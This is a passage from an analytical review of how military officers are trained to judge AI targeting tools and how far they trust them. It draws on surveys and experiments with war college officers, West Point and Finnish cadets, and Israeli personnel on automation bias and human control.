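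Students on Australia's Command and Staff Course spent six days on ethics in March 2019. Throughout those days, fourteen groups considered one question about the use of military power in this century, and Alsworth compiled their answers in *What is the Most Significant Ethical Challenge*. Officers probably learn more from defending an answer to colleagues than from clicking through slides. Much less is publicly available in English about staff colleges elsewhere. Researchers at Finland's National Defence University have argued for a corps of specialist AI officers and basic AI knowledge for every military leader.

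### What students absorb

Teaching a norm doesn't guarantee that students will adopt it. Brooks, Robinson and Urben (2022), in *What Makes a Military Professional*, surveyed 1,468 West Point cadets about one of the most basic norms of the American military profession, that officers stay out of party politics and leave policy to civilians. They sorted the answers into five patterns, which they called orthodox, unorthodox, inconsistent, non-committal and motivated. About a quarter of the cadets were in the motivated group, which kept to the norm when it was convenient and dropped it when it clashed with their party loyalties.

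West Point had emphasised that service members shouldn't discuss politics on social media, and only 13 per cent of the cadets surveyed thought doing so was acceptable, according to Military Times' *First survey of West Point cadets' attitudes about civil-military relations raises concerns* (2020). But 28 per cent indicated that they wouldn't resist civilian orders that threatened the country's democratic traditions. A military law expert told the newspaper that this question was vague and that cadets might act differently when they faced a real order.

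An early version of the study, *Huntington, Janowitz, or None of the Above* (2020), describes a list experiment, a method for getting more honest answers to sensitive questions. Researchers show people a list of statements and ask only how many they agree with. Some people's list includes an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' averages is an estimate of the share who agree with it. The paper reports that a significant number of cadets put following orders ahead of upholding democratic traditions.

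None of these questions concerned AI. But if a quarter of cadets drop a central norm when it conflicts with their politics, some officers may also drop the norm of checking the software when they are tired or their commander wants more targets. Nearly every officer would tell a researcher that a human must judge each strike, so a list experiment with the statement "I have approved a target without looking at the video" could reveal more than asking them directly.

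No public study appears to have trained one group of officers in AI, left a similar group untrained, and compared how well the two groups caught a machine's mistakes. The experiment behind Defense One's headline that cadets "can be trained" compared cadets with members of the public and didn't test a course. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training explains the difference between the two groups. The cadets took part in May 2025, before the Class of 2029 arrived and AI105 became compulsory. Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the US military.

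Two accounts of AI-enabled wargaming at the staff college are even less informative, because neither gives test scores or a comparison group. The U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* describes a wargame that instructors built in a little over a week at no cost, and calls its one-day test a success. Defense.info's commentary *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) says a wargame at the college in November 2025 helped novice planners apply doctrine more deeply. It argues that such games should become the default in all the college's planning exercises.

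The closest measured evidence concerns training in the law of war, or international humanitarian law (IHL). Andrew Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war*, compared three routes to becoming a US Army officer: four years at West Point, part-time training at a civilian university, and a three-month course. He surveyed 1,126 trainees, some at the beginning of their training and some at the end. He asked them, among other things, whether they would risk their own unit's safety to limit civilian deaths.

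At the start, trainees on all three routes were ambivalent or put their own troops first. The two lighter programmes barely changed this, but West Point cadets near graduation put civilians first. Civilian university students showed no similar shift, so growing older and getting a degree probably don't explain the cadets' change. The lighter training had some effect when the choice was between protecting civilians and achieving a military objective.

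Bell also asked combat veterans about their leaders in Iraq and Afghanistan. They reported that West Point graduates enforced the law of war more often than other officers, but enforced other rules about as often. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because people who choose West Point may differ from those who choose a three-month course, and the veterans relied on memory. The related journal article, *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint*, concludes that soldiers may need intensive training to put civilians' safety ahead of their own.

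If the same holds for AI, a two-day course could teach officers how a program fails without changing what they do under pressure. A college could test this easily by hiding the same kinds of errors in an exercise before and after the course.

### The officer who judges and answers for it

In August 2009, Ray Ramos's platoon of US Army Rangers was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location. One Ranger was shot and wounded, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls immediately telling his commander that it was "my decision and my responsibility".

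The story is an unusual defence of human judgment because the human got it wrong. Ramos accepts that software might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. He also thinks autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as high altitude or the open ocean, but he opposes their use in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to work out which. In his view, AI "computes; it does not judge", and more data won't change that.

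Ramos's claim that AI "structurally cannot" do what a human does there is weak. Current AI models can already describe a scene and suggest what the people in it are doing, and armies can test how reliably they do so in a ruined street. His point about responsibility doesn't depend on the results. He could go to the commander and take the blame for the mistake because he had made the decision and knew what he had relied on, and a program couldn't do that even if it had a lower error rate.

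*The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, applies the same idea to the whole profession. It argues that professionals will stand out for "their judgement, responsibility and commitment to each other" rather than for their hardware, and that courage may in future include challenging a machine's recommendation under pressure.

The article also identifies a problem with this self-image. A commander who approves a strike without understanding why the software recommended it takes the blame for a decision he or she didn't really control. Scholars call this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An officer who proudly says "my responsibility" might therefore make a bad system look acceptable, because there is always somebody to blame. Ramos could judge how far to trust his snipers because he knew them.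 An officer who knows nothing about how the software reached its answer can accept punishment, but that does little to prevent the next mistake.

The article therefore recommends practice as well as principles. Leaders would work out their own plans before comparing them with the software's, and train with the AI switched off, which might also limit moral deskilling. Instructors would use exercises in which the software makes plausible but flawed recommendations. The aim is to make questioning the machine a trained habit rather than "an act of courage". That seems right, because an army can't rely on tired lieutenants always being brave.

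### The officer who decides faster

Many military writers admire a different officer, one who wins by acting before the enemy can respond. Officers often describe combat as a race through the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act). The Australian article reports that AI cut parts of the targeting process from minutes to seconds in the US Army's Project Convergence experiments. The Naval War College wants its graduates to "delegate confidently". An officer could easily apply that lesson to machines, though the college means delegation more broadly.

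Judgment and speed conflict when a launcher appears beside a clinic and an officer asks for a second sensor, which shows judgment but slows the decision. Most writers try to reconcile the two by saying that AI will sort the data and leave people more time to think. That can happen if commanders use the time saved to study each target, but the European general who wants 3,000 targets a day would presumably use it to find more targets.

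There is also a moral case for speed, because a commander who hesitates may lose soldiers and a launcher that gets away may fire on a town. The Australian article accepts much of this and supports using AI to shorten decision loops, but it warns that a faster loop can also spread false information faster. Its best example of a compromise is from artillery, where Australian gunners let a computer calculate the firing data, then check the result by hand against maps and safety limits before they fire. The check takes time but doesn't depend on the computer being right.

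### Officers who tried to define control

Some officers have tried to make "meaningful human control" usable for commanders. Lieutenant Colonel Adam Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, rejects both a ban on autonomous weapons and the view that existing law is enough. In *Taming Killer Robots* (2019), he calls the control standard "useless, and potentially harmful" unless someone defines it in practical terms. He proposes judging each weapon by time, geography and discernment.

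One of his examples shows why a single factor wouldn't be enough. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for enemy radars for up to two and a half hours with no operator in control, and much can change on the ground in that time. But it searches only for radars that match its settings, and these are much easier to tell apart from civilian objects than a truck in a wood is. A weapon that looked for "suspicious vehicles" for ten minutes could be more dangerous.

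Colonel Ryan Bell, a US Army War College fellow, says in *Navigating the Minefield* (2025) that meaningful human control requires awareness of the situation, a system whose actions people can interpret, the ability to intervene, and clear accountability. He wants stricter controls as autonomy increases, and rules of engagement adapted to autonomous weapons. If an enemy jams communications, he would still allow limited autonomous responses under strict conditions set beforehand.

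That exception drops one of his four requirements, the ability to intervene, and the history he recounts shows why that is dangerous. Between the world wars, the United States supported rules against sinking merchant ships without warning, then used unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Bell concludes that a country fighting a strong enemy will be under great pressure to relax its rules on autonomous weapons too.

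Cook's factors, especially time and geography, are easier to write into an order than Bell's, but Bell's are closer to what an investigator would want to know after a bad strike. Neither officer gives a figure for how much control is enough. Both use the word "control", which American diplomats have resisted in Geneva, so officers' professional writing doesn't simply repeat official policy.

### New jobs and new habits

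CSET proposes giving military units a "responsible AI officer", modelled on the people who run safety programmes. This officer would teach colleagues about the systems, pass on new information and report mistakes to higher authority. The post would be much closer to the operators than the senior post that Britain's JSP 936 requires. The Australian article describes an "AI officer" who supervised algorithms in trials with Britain and the United States. The US Army has also created a career path for officers who specialise in AI (*Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers*).

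A specialist could tell a commander that the software does badly in forests, which few commanders would know. But everyone else may then stop asking about its limits. If the AI officer has approved the program, a duty officer may treat each recommendation as already checked, although nobody has looked at the specific target.

CSET also proposes that operators involved in lethal strikes pass an exam, that units renew their certification regularly, and that the responsible AI officer record system flaws and user errors, as the services already do with mishaps. The records may be the most valuable of these measures, because officers need them to judge how much to trust a system. But targeting errors can be harder to notice than aircraft crashes. A strike on a fuel tanker, for example, may be recorded as a destroyed launcher. Commanders would also need to protect people who report their own errors,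 or the records will mostly contain software flaws.

Nadibaidze's *Map of Practices*, the collection of expert proposals from the AutoPractices project, covers a system's life in nine stages, from before development to review or retirement. It defines human agency as the ability to understand a system and foresee its effects, to decide in time, and to act in a way that changes how the system is used. By this definition, officers lack agency if they understand the software but have no time to stop a strike, or if they can stop it but don't know when they should.

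Some of the map's proposals are practical. Designers should show users which tasks belong to the person and which to the machine, and give them a way to see when the system isn't working as planned. Different people should cross-check decisions at different stages. The map also recommends "trust but verify", which is harder to apply. An officer who verifies every recommendation saves little time by using the software, so somebody has to decide which ones to check.

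### Who writes, and who doesn't

Course descriptions list what a college intends to teach, and colleges write them partly to impress applicants and senior officers. Exercise records would be better evidence of what officers learn. They could show, for instance, how many majors approved a strike on a tanker after the software misidentified it as a launcher. Some colleges may have such figures, but they don't appear to have published any.

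Journals have a different bias. Cook's paper came through a writing competition at the Air Force's law school and appeared in June 2019, twenty months after the publisher accepted it. Both his paper and Ryan Bell's carry the usual notice that the opinions are the author's own. The notice lets officers disagree with policy, though those who hope for promotion may not do so. Bell also discloses that ChatGPT edited a section of his paper for grammar and clarity. That seems harmless, but readers will learn less about how officers think from their prose as more of them write this way.

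People also tend to write when they have a proposal to make or, like Ramos, a mistake they can't forget. An officer who approves forty targets in a night and sees nothing to discuss is much less likely to submit an article to a journal.

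## Surveys of what officers trust and would permit

Most officers never write for a journal, so researchers survey them to learn their views. The most detailed results so far are in Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). In October 2023, Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military will choose future generals and admirals from among them.

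The sample is small, with nearly 100 usable responses and more than 800 ratings, according to *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024), an earlier article on the same survey. Lushenko warns in the article that the officers don't represent the US military as a whole, or even the Army and Navy.

### How a conjoint experiment works

A colonel who is asked whether humans should control weapons will almost certainly say yes, because the answer requires no trade-off. A conjoint experiment avoids this problem by having people rate whole packages of features. A computer picks the features of each package at random, and the researcher then works out which ones affected the ratings.

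Lushenko asked each officer to imagine a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. The officer then read nine facts about it:

- whether it works on the ground, in the air or in space
- what it does (for example, carry out strikes, collect intelligence or protect troops)
- how precise it is
- whether a person operates it manually, shares control with it or leaves it fully autonomous
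- how many civilians die
- how many friendly soldiers it saves
- how much it contributes to the mission
- whether there is international regulation, US regulation or none
- which other country has adopted it

The officer rated the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), then did the same for eight more random combinations. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral.

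Suppose an officer gives a 4 to a drone that shares control with its operator, gathers intelligence and harms nobody. She gives a 2 to a fully autonomous drone that bombs a target and kills 20 civilians. Nobody can tell from this comparison whether the autonomy, the bombing or the deaths lowered her second rating.

Across the 800 ratings, average trust was 0.68 for scenarios with shared control and 0.59 for those with full autonomy. Because the computer assigned the features of each scenario at random, both groups contain roughly the same mix of missions, death tolls and regulations. The gap of 0.09 is the "average marginal component effect" of full autonomy, meaning how far the average rating moves when that one feature changes and the others vary as before. On the original five-point scale, it is a little over a third of a point.

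Random assignment also produces some odd combinations, such as a communications relay that kills civilians. The officers still answered fairly consistently. When Lushenko showed them one scenario twice, before and after the nine tasks, their two answers matched 87 per cent of the time.

### What moved the officers' trust

| Feature of the scenario | Mean trust (0 to 1) | Same score on the 1-to-5 scale |
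|---|---|---|
| Shared control | 0.68 | 3.7 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| Highest precision | 0.70 | 3.8 |
| Lowest precision | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| Intelligence collection | 0.68 | 3.7 |
| International regulation | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| US regulation | 0.66 | 3.6 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 | 2.9 |

Civilian deaths affected trust far more than any other factor. Trust was 0.31 lower at the highest level of deaths than at the lowest (none to two), a drop more than three times the effect of full autonomy. Officers trusted a system less if it killed more than about 20 civilians, however much it contributed to the mission.

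Some officers applied their own rules about civilian deaths. One would accept them if the system "saves at least as many US soldiers". The law of war has no such rule, so an officer can take civilian deaths seriously and still use a test that a military lawyer would question.

On average, these officers preferred human control without rejecting autonomy. The result for full autonomy was 0.59, and the whole margin of error (0.56 to 0.62) is above the midpoint of the scale. Lushenko instead stresses the officers' scepticism, and several of their comments support him. One wrote, "Human interaction is vital and AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision."

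That average covers every kind of mission, including harmless ones. Lushenko found that the combination of full autonomy and strikes reduced trust by 0.12. An average can also hide a split between officers who would trust an autonomous system and officers who never would.

The officers trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible. They seem to have wanted the machine to do part of the work, which makes it harder to read the survey as support for meaningful human control.

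Precision could matter more in the long run. Going from the lowest to the highest precision raised trust by 0.11, slightly more than full autonomy lowered it. Assuming the two effects add up, officers would trust a very precise autonomous system about as much as a less precise one that shares control with a person. Their preference for human control would then be partly a judgment about reliability, and it could weaken as the software improves. It wouldn't weaken for everyone. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," while accepting that AI is a big part of the future.

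Huntington's and Abbott's theories suggested that officers would let software sort information but resist letting it carry out strikes. The survey fits this only loosely, since officers trusted AI for intelligence collection just 0.07 more than AI for strikes.

International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Lushenko emphasizes this result, which is striking because US diplomats have resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. But US regulation raised trust almost as much, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that officers wanted somebody to regulate the technology. They may respect the law, or, as Lushenko also suggests, they may want outside rules because these spread the blame when civilians die.

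It made no clear difference where the system operated or which other country had it. Some officers said they felt less confident if China had adopted the same technology, since China might also have worked out how to counter it.

The article presents these results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as how to respond in a crisis. But the officers read about a technology that army units adopt in a big war, and in *Trust but verify* Lushenko had treated the same answers as evidence about the battlefield, which seems the more natural reading. The officers did not see software recommending a particular target, such as a truck, so applying the results to decision-support systems requires a further inference.

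### Approving what they don't trust

Lushenko ran a second experiment at the same two colleges in the same month, which he describes in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023). He gave each officer one of five descriptions of military AI and asked them to rate their trust in it and their support for it. Four of the descriptions combined a level of decision (tactical or strategic) with a type of oversight (human or machine). The fifth was a baseline that specified neither.

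Officers were most wary of AI that makes strategy under machine oversight. Compared with the baseline, trust in it was 18.8 per cent lower and support 18.3 per cent lower. But support for tactical AI under machine oversight was about 6.5 per cent above the baseline, and officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Researchers call this tactical use "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body, because the machine directs and the humans fight.

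Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox" and suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace forms of warfare that go against their own preferences. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko says that senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because their superiors keep telling them that AI will transform warfare.

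Military culture can't be the whole explanation, because *Exploring the artificial intelligence "trust paradox"* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap among the American public. Lushenko defines trust as the belief that a technology will reliably perform as expected, and people often have good reasons to back something unreliable, so the gap may not be much of a paradox. An officer might want an imperfect targeting program because the enemy has one, or because she expects her staff to catch its mistakes. A notice for a 2026 talk by Lushenko at the Australian National University, *Military and Public Attitudes for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, also attributes the pattern partly to perceived benefits.

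The gap could still weaken human control. A colonel who backs a program despite private doubts is relying on someone of lower rank to check it, but the lieutenant who receives it may assume the colonel backed it because it works, and check it less. A staff could then end up relying on software that few of its members trust. Lushenko didn't test this, and officers who support a technology in a questionnaire might not approve a strike with it.

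### Cadets, colonels and schooling

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. According to *Trust but verify*, the cadets trusted AI more than the war college officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially ones that contributed a lot to the mission.

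Lushenko doesn't attribute this to misplaced optimism, and the cadets may have made a deliberate trade. The trade is still worrying in targeting, where lower accuracy means more fuel tankers mislabelled as launchers. These cadets will be the junior officers working at the screens, several ranks below the people who trust the software less.

In a related study, *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and Sparrow examined the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI. According to Lushenko's later summary, respondents distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, cared whether its use complied with the law, and did not endorse leaving decisions entirely to machines.

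The data can't establish that rank or experience makes officers more careful. The two groups also differ in age, education and how the military selected them, and a 20-year-old cadet in 2023 grew up with different technology from a 45-year-old commander. Separating these influences would require following the same cadets for 20 years, and the technology would change greatly in that time.

In the 2023 experiment, officers with more education trusted military AI less. Lushenko takes this to mean that officers who know more have more questions, though those who pursue further degrees may already have been more sceptical. Finnish researchers who compared their results with American and Australian surveys concluded that trust rises as officers understand how a system works. The two findings are compatible if general education makes officers doubt claims about AI, while learning how a particular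 system works gives them a reason to rely on it.

In the podcast, Lushenko says that cadets "can be trained to trust" minotaur warfare. Whether that would be good depends on the system. Adam Henschke, a philosopher, replies that whether people trust a technology is separate from whether it is trustworthy. Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, adds that people who grow up with a technology may understand it better, or may have stopped noticing what is wrong with it. A survey of how much cadets trust AI can't show which is true, because it doesn't measure how much they should trust it.

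### Finland, Australia and Britain

The best recent comparison is Turunen and Keinonen's *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 134 officers on the Finnish general staff course between 2023 and 2025, 69 per cent of those invited. Most had served for ten to fifteen years, which puts them between the American cadets and the war college students in experience.

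The questions also covered what the officers would allow AI to do. One statement was that advanced AI could independently manage a precisely limited operation, including giving orders to soldiers. Many officers objected that a human must make any decision about lethal force and be accountable for it. Others would make exceptions, with some saying AI might as well give an order when there was practically no alternative to that order, and some willing to let AI give orders to autonomous systems but not to people.

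Officers also responded to the statement that an officer could rely directly on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield. Many said they would if the system had performed well in testing and they could understand how it worked. Others said "not yet", which again suggests that some of the resistance comes from doubts about reliability.

Turunen and Keinonen sum up the officers' position as "human-on-the-loop", although they also report that some officers wanted a human "in the loop", a stricter standard because a person must approve each attack. Almost everybody in these surveys wants a human involved, but that doesn't settle what human control requires, which diplomats have debated for a decade.

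The Finns often justified military AI by pointing out that Russia uses it. Turunen and Keinonen see the same reasoning among American officers. Lushenko's 2023 experiment offers some support for this, since officers who felt that other countries' adoption of AI left America no choice but to adopt it also tended to trust AI more. Yet in the conjoint experiment, telling officers that China or Russia had the technology made no difference to their trust. Officers may therefore accept that competition makes AI necessary without becoming more confident that it works.

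Australia has the longest record of these surveys. In 2019 researchers surveyed more than 800 cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy to learn what made these future officers willing to deploy alongside autonomous systems. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes the study as probably the largest of its kind. *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems* (Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka, 2025) also draws on a survey of the academy's cadets. The 2019 answers are now mainly of historical interest, and they are hard to compare with the American numbers because the researchers didn't randomly vary the weapons' features.

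*Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025) can't confirm the American results, though Lushenko cites it as a sign that senior British officers judge AI by much the same factors as Americans do. The study was about human augmentation, which means using science or technology to push a person's body or mind beyond its normal limits. The researchers held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving personnel on ethical principles such as informed consent, privacy and accountability. A soldier's consent to a performance-enhancing implant has little to do with an officer's trust in a target recommendation.

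### The approved answer, then and now

Lushenko's officers trusted shared control most, but their answers may reflect what they knew their superiors would like to hear. In 2023 the Pentagon was telling officers both that humans must exercise judgment and that AI was essential to winning the next war, and shared control is consistent with both messages.

A conjoint experiment reduces the pressure on officers to give the expected answer, because an officer who marks down an autonomous system could be reacting to any of eight other features. It doesn't remove that pressure, and Lushenko acknowledges that trust in AI can be partly a performance, since commanders set the culture in which their subordinates adopt AI. The Finnish survey may have pushed officers harder toward approval, because it asked them to assume that each proposal was legal and that other NATO members had already approved something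 similar.

A bigger problem is that the answers date from October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Few of these officers can have worked with anything like the software that US headquarters use today. AI has improved greatly since then, and American forces have used it to help find targets in a war with Iran. The average levels of trust are probably out of date. The pattern in the answers may have changed less, because officers still have the same reasons to dislike civilian deaths and value precision.

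By autumn 2025, most answers from Finnish student officers favored using AI as widely as possible, arguing that limiting it to routine tasks would give the enemy the advantage. This was a marked shift from the 2023 answers, but the students were different, so individual officers may not have changed their minds. The newest American answers come from West Point cadets, whom Kahn and colleagues questioned in May 2025 as part of an experiment. No one appears to have repeated Lushenko's survey at the war colleges since the Pentagon adopted its "AI-first" policy in January 2026.

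### What a rating leaves out

Officers in Lushenko's survey read how many civilians the system would kill, how many soldiers it would save and how precise it was, and then decided whether to trust it. No commander has that information before a strike. The officer in the 0247 case had a confidence score of 0.94 and ninety seconds to decide. The survey therefore shows which results officers care about, but not whether they would trust the software without knowing the results.

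Lushenko also concedes that a questionnaire can't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. This limits the survey as evidence against the claim that commanders defer to machines. Lushenko thinks his results contradict that claim, and they do count against the idea that officers have blind faith in AI. But he measured officers' beliefs, not their behavior, and people often defer without noticing.

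A war college could fairly easily keep each officer's survey ratings and compare them with the number of planted errors the officer caught in a later exercise.

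## Controlled experiments with cadets and soldiers

Experiments can show whether people act on the doubts they express in surveys. Researchers give participants advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they follow it. They can also tell some participants that the advice comes from a machine and others that it comes from a person, and see whether the source affects how often they follow it.

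Three experiments of this kind have used military participants: West Point cadets, Australian trainee officers and a large sample of Israeli personnel. None found that participants followed the machine blindly. But the researchers measured different things, and some of their figures are easy to misread.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The West Point experiment reuses a task from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023), which tested about 9,000 adults in 2022, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, based on the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five clear pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.

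Ten test rounds followed. In the first five, participants had ten seconds and could see only part of some features. In the last five, they had seven seconds, and one feature was completely hidden. After each answer, a "team member" usually offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The computer randomly varied whether this adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

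Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Much of the advice was right and some of the changes were improvements, so this figure is not a rate of automation bias. Participants switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human. When the adviser was still in testing, they preferred the AI, perhaps because they expect a half-trained person to make more mistakes than half-finished software.

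Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how people's background in AI affected their reliance on it. They combined familiarity, experience and a short quiz score into one index. People at the bottom of the index switched after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with some background and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

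If they are right, a short AI course could make officers trust software more before further study makes them careful. But the differences are modest, and few people scored near the top of the index. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions perfectly.

### What cadets did with wrong advice

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets. They invited 529 cadets from a required international relations course, whose director offered volunteers a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points. The median cadet finished in 12 minutes. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

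They counted mistakes only in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | West Point cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Recorded as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
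| Estimated chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second and last percentages for following wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds would be expected to include it. The actual total of 516 is close to that, so it must include rounds in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow.

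If the AI was wrong in half of the 516 rounds, the cadets made 20 mistakes in about 258 opportunities, or 8 per cent. The civilians made 143 in about 796, or 18 per cent. The regression by Kahn and colleagues, which includes only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and other factors, gives similar rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The cadets' estimate is less certain, with a margin of error from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent, because it is based on only 20 mistakes.

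Even these figures may understate the gap. The task has only two possible answers, so wrong advice matches the answer of anyone who has already answered wrongly and can't mislead them. If first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice contradicted a correct cadet about 200 times and a correct civilian about 410 times. On that assumption, cadets gave up a correct answer in about one case in ten, and civilians in about one in three. This is a rough estimate, since people were probably less accurate under time pressure.

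The civilians' practice score of 52 per cent also makes their behaviour look more reasonable. Guessing on a two-way choice would score about 50 per cent, and they knew from the practice feedback how badly they were doing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser with "extensive testing", even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

### Rejections that may have been agreements

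Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. In the table, cadets rejected correct advice more than eleven times as often as they followed wrong advice. This comparison has a problem, but it would otherwise be strong evidence against the idea that future officers defer to machines.

A cadet who correctly calls an aircraft friendly, sees that the AI agrees, and keeps the answer hasn't rejected any advice. Yet the researchers defined following advice as switching to it, and the totals suggest that they counted many such cases as aversion. If cadets' first answers were as accurate as during practice, correct advice would have contradicted them only about 60 times. Most of the 229 recorded rejections would then be agreements. Among the civilians, up to about half of the 718 recorded rejections could be real.

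Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their first answers. The nearly identical rates of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent are therefore weak evidence that the two groups were equally averse, or that aversion is the more common fault. A fair comparison of the two faults would use only the rounds in which the adviser and the participant disagreed, and measure how often participants wrongly followed the adviser and how often they wrongly rejected its advice.

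### Calibrated or just stubborn

Regardless of who advised them, the cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians did, in 14 per cent of rounds with advice compared with 23 per cent. A person who rarely changes an answer will seldom follow bad advice but will also fail to use good advice. Some of the cadets' resistance to wrong advice may therefore simply be self-confidence, which officer training tends to encourage.

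There is better evidence of judgment in which advisers they listened to. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had been through extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when it hadn't. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5 against 6.1 per cent). The young civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. (These rates are about half of those in the paper's summary tables, and Kahn and colleagues don't reconcile the two, so the ratios are safer to use than the levels.)

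This is roughly what armed forces want from calibrated trust, since an adviser's record should matter more than whether it is a machine. But the computer chose right and wrong advice at random for every kind of adviser, so the "tested" one was no more accurate than the other, and the cadets were responding to its description. In a headquarters, that description might come from the company that sold the software, so an officer who trusts well-tested systems still needs to know who tested them and on what terrain.

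The cadets' opinions of AI were a poor guide to their behaviour. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by a margin of 7 percentage points, while young civilians agreed by a margin of 27 points. Yet the cadets gave advice from AI about the same weight as advice from the human analyst.

### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues concede that their comparison can't prove that West Point's training explains the result, because the two groups differ in too many other ways.

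West Point selects its students, and its cadets were much better at the task before receiving any advice. In the nine-country study, people who got every practice picture wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. Skill alone may not explain the cadets' result, because the gap remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores. But five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill, so adjusting for those scores can easily miss part of its effect.

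The groups also took the test three years apart. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and by May 2025 many students had seen a chatbot confidently state something false. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little since 2022. That is harder to believe of university students under 26, so a civilian student in 2025 might have been as wary as a cadet.

The two groups also differed in nationality, since the cadets attended one American academy and the civilians came from nine countries. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the civilians, and 59 per cent of the cadets had a scientific or technical education, compared with 36 per cent of the civilians. The cadets also expected to use such systems in combat one day, which gave them a reason to take a dull identification task seriously.

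The cadets scored much higher on the index of AI background, but in the regression that index did not predict who would follow wrong advice. This counts against the idea that learning about AI made the difference, although the regression may have missed a curve like the one in the nine-country study, in which reliance rises and then falls. Something else about West Point, or about the people who go there, could have protected the cadets. A proper test would be a trial with trained and untrained groups, but comparing first-year with final-year cadets would be a start.

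### A human officer's word against a machine's

The Israeli study used a task much closer to the work of a targeting staff. For *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky reconstructed the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. They then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In the basic comparison, according to the researchers' project page at the University of Haifa, participants receive intelligence on a target from either AI or human analysts and assess it.

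Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike on a human intelligence officer's information than on an AI system's. The gap was widest when the expected harm to civilians was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. They call the result "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" in the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*.

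Neither account gives the size of the gap, which matters because with more than 2,000 participants, researchers can detect differences too small to have much effect on a war. The gap also doesn't show how often participants approved strikes overall. Suppose, hypothetically, that they approved 90 of 100 strikes when a human officer recommended them and 80 of 100 when a machine did. They would have clearly preferred the human but still approved most of the machine's recommendations. If 30 of the 100 targets were mistakes, both groups would have been far too trusting.

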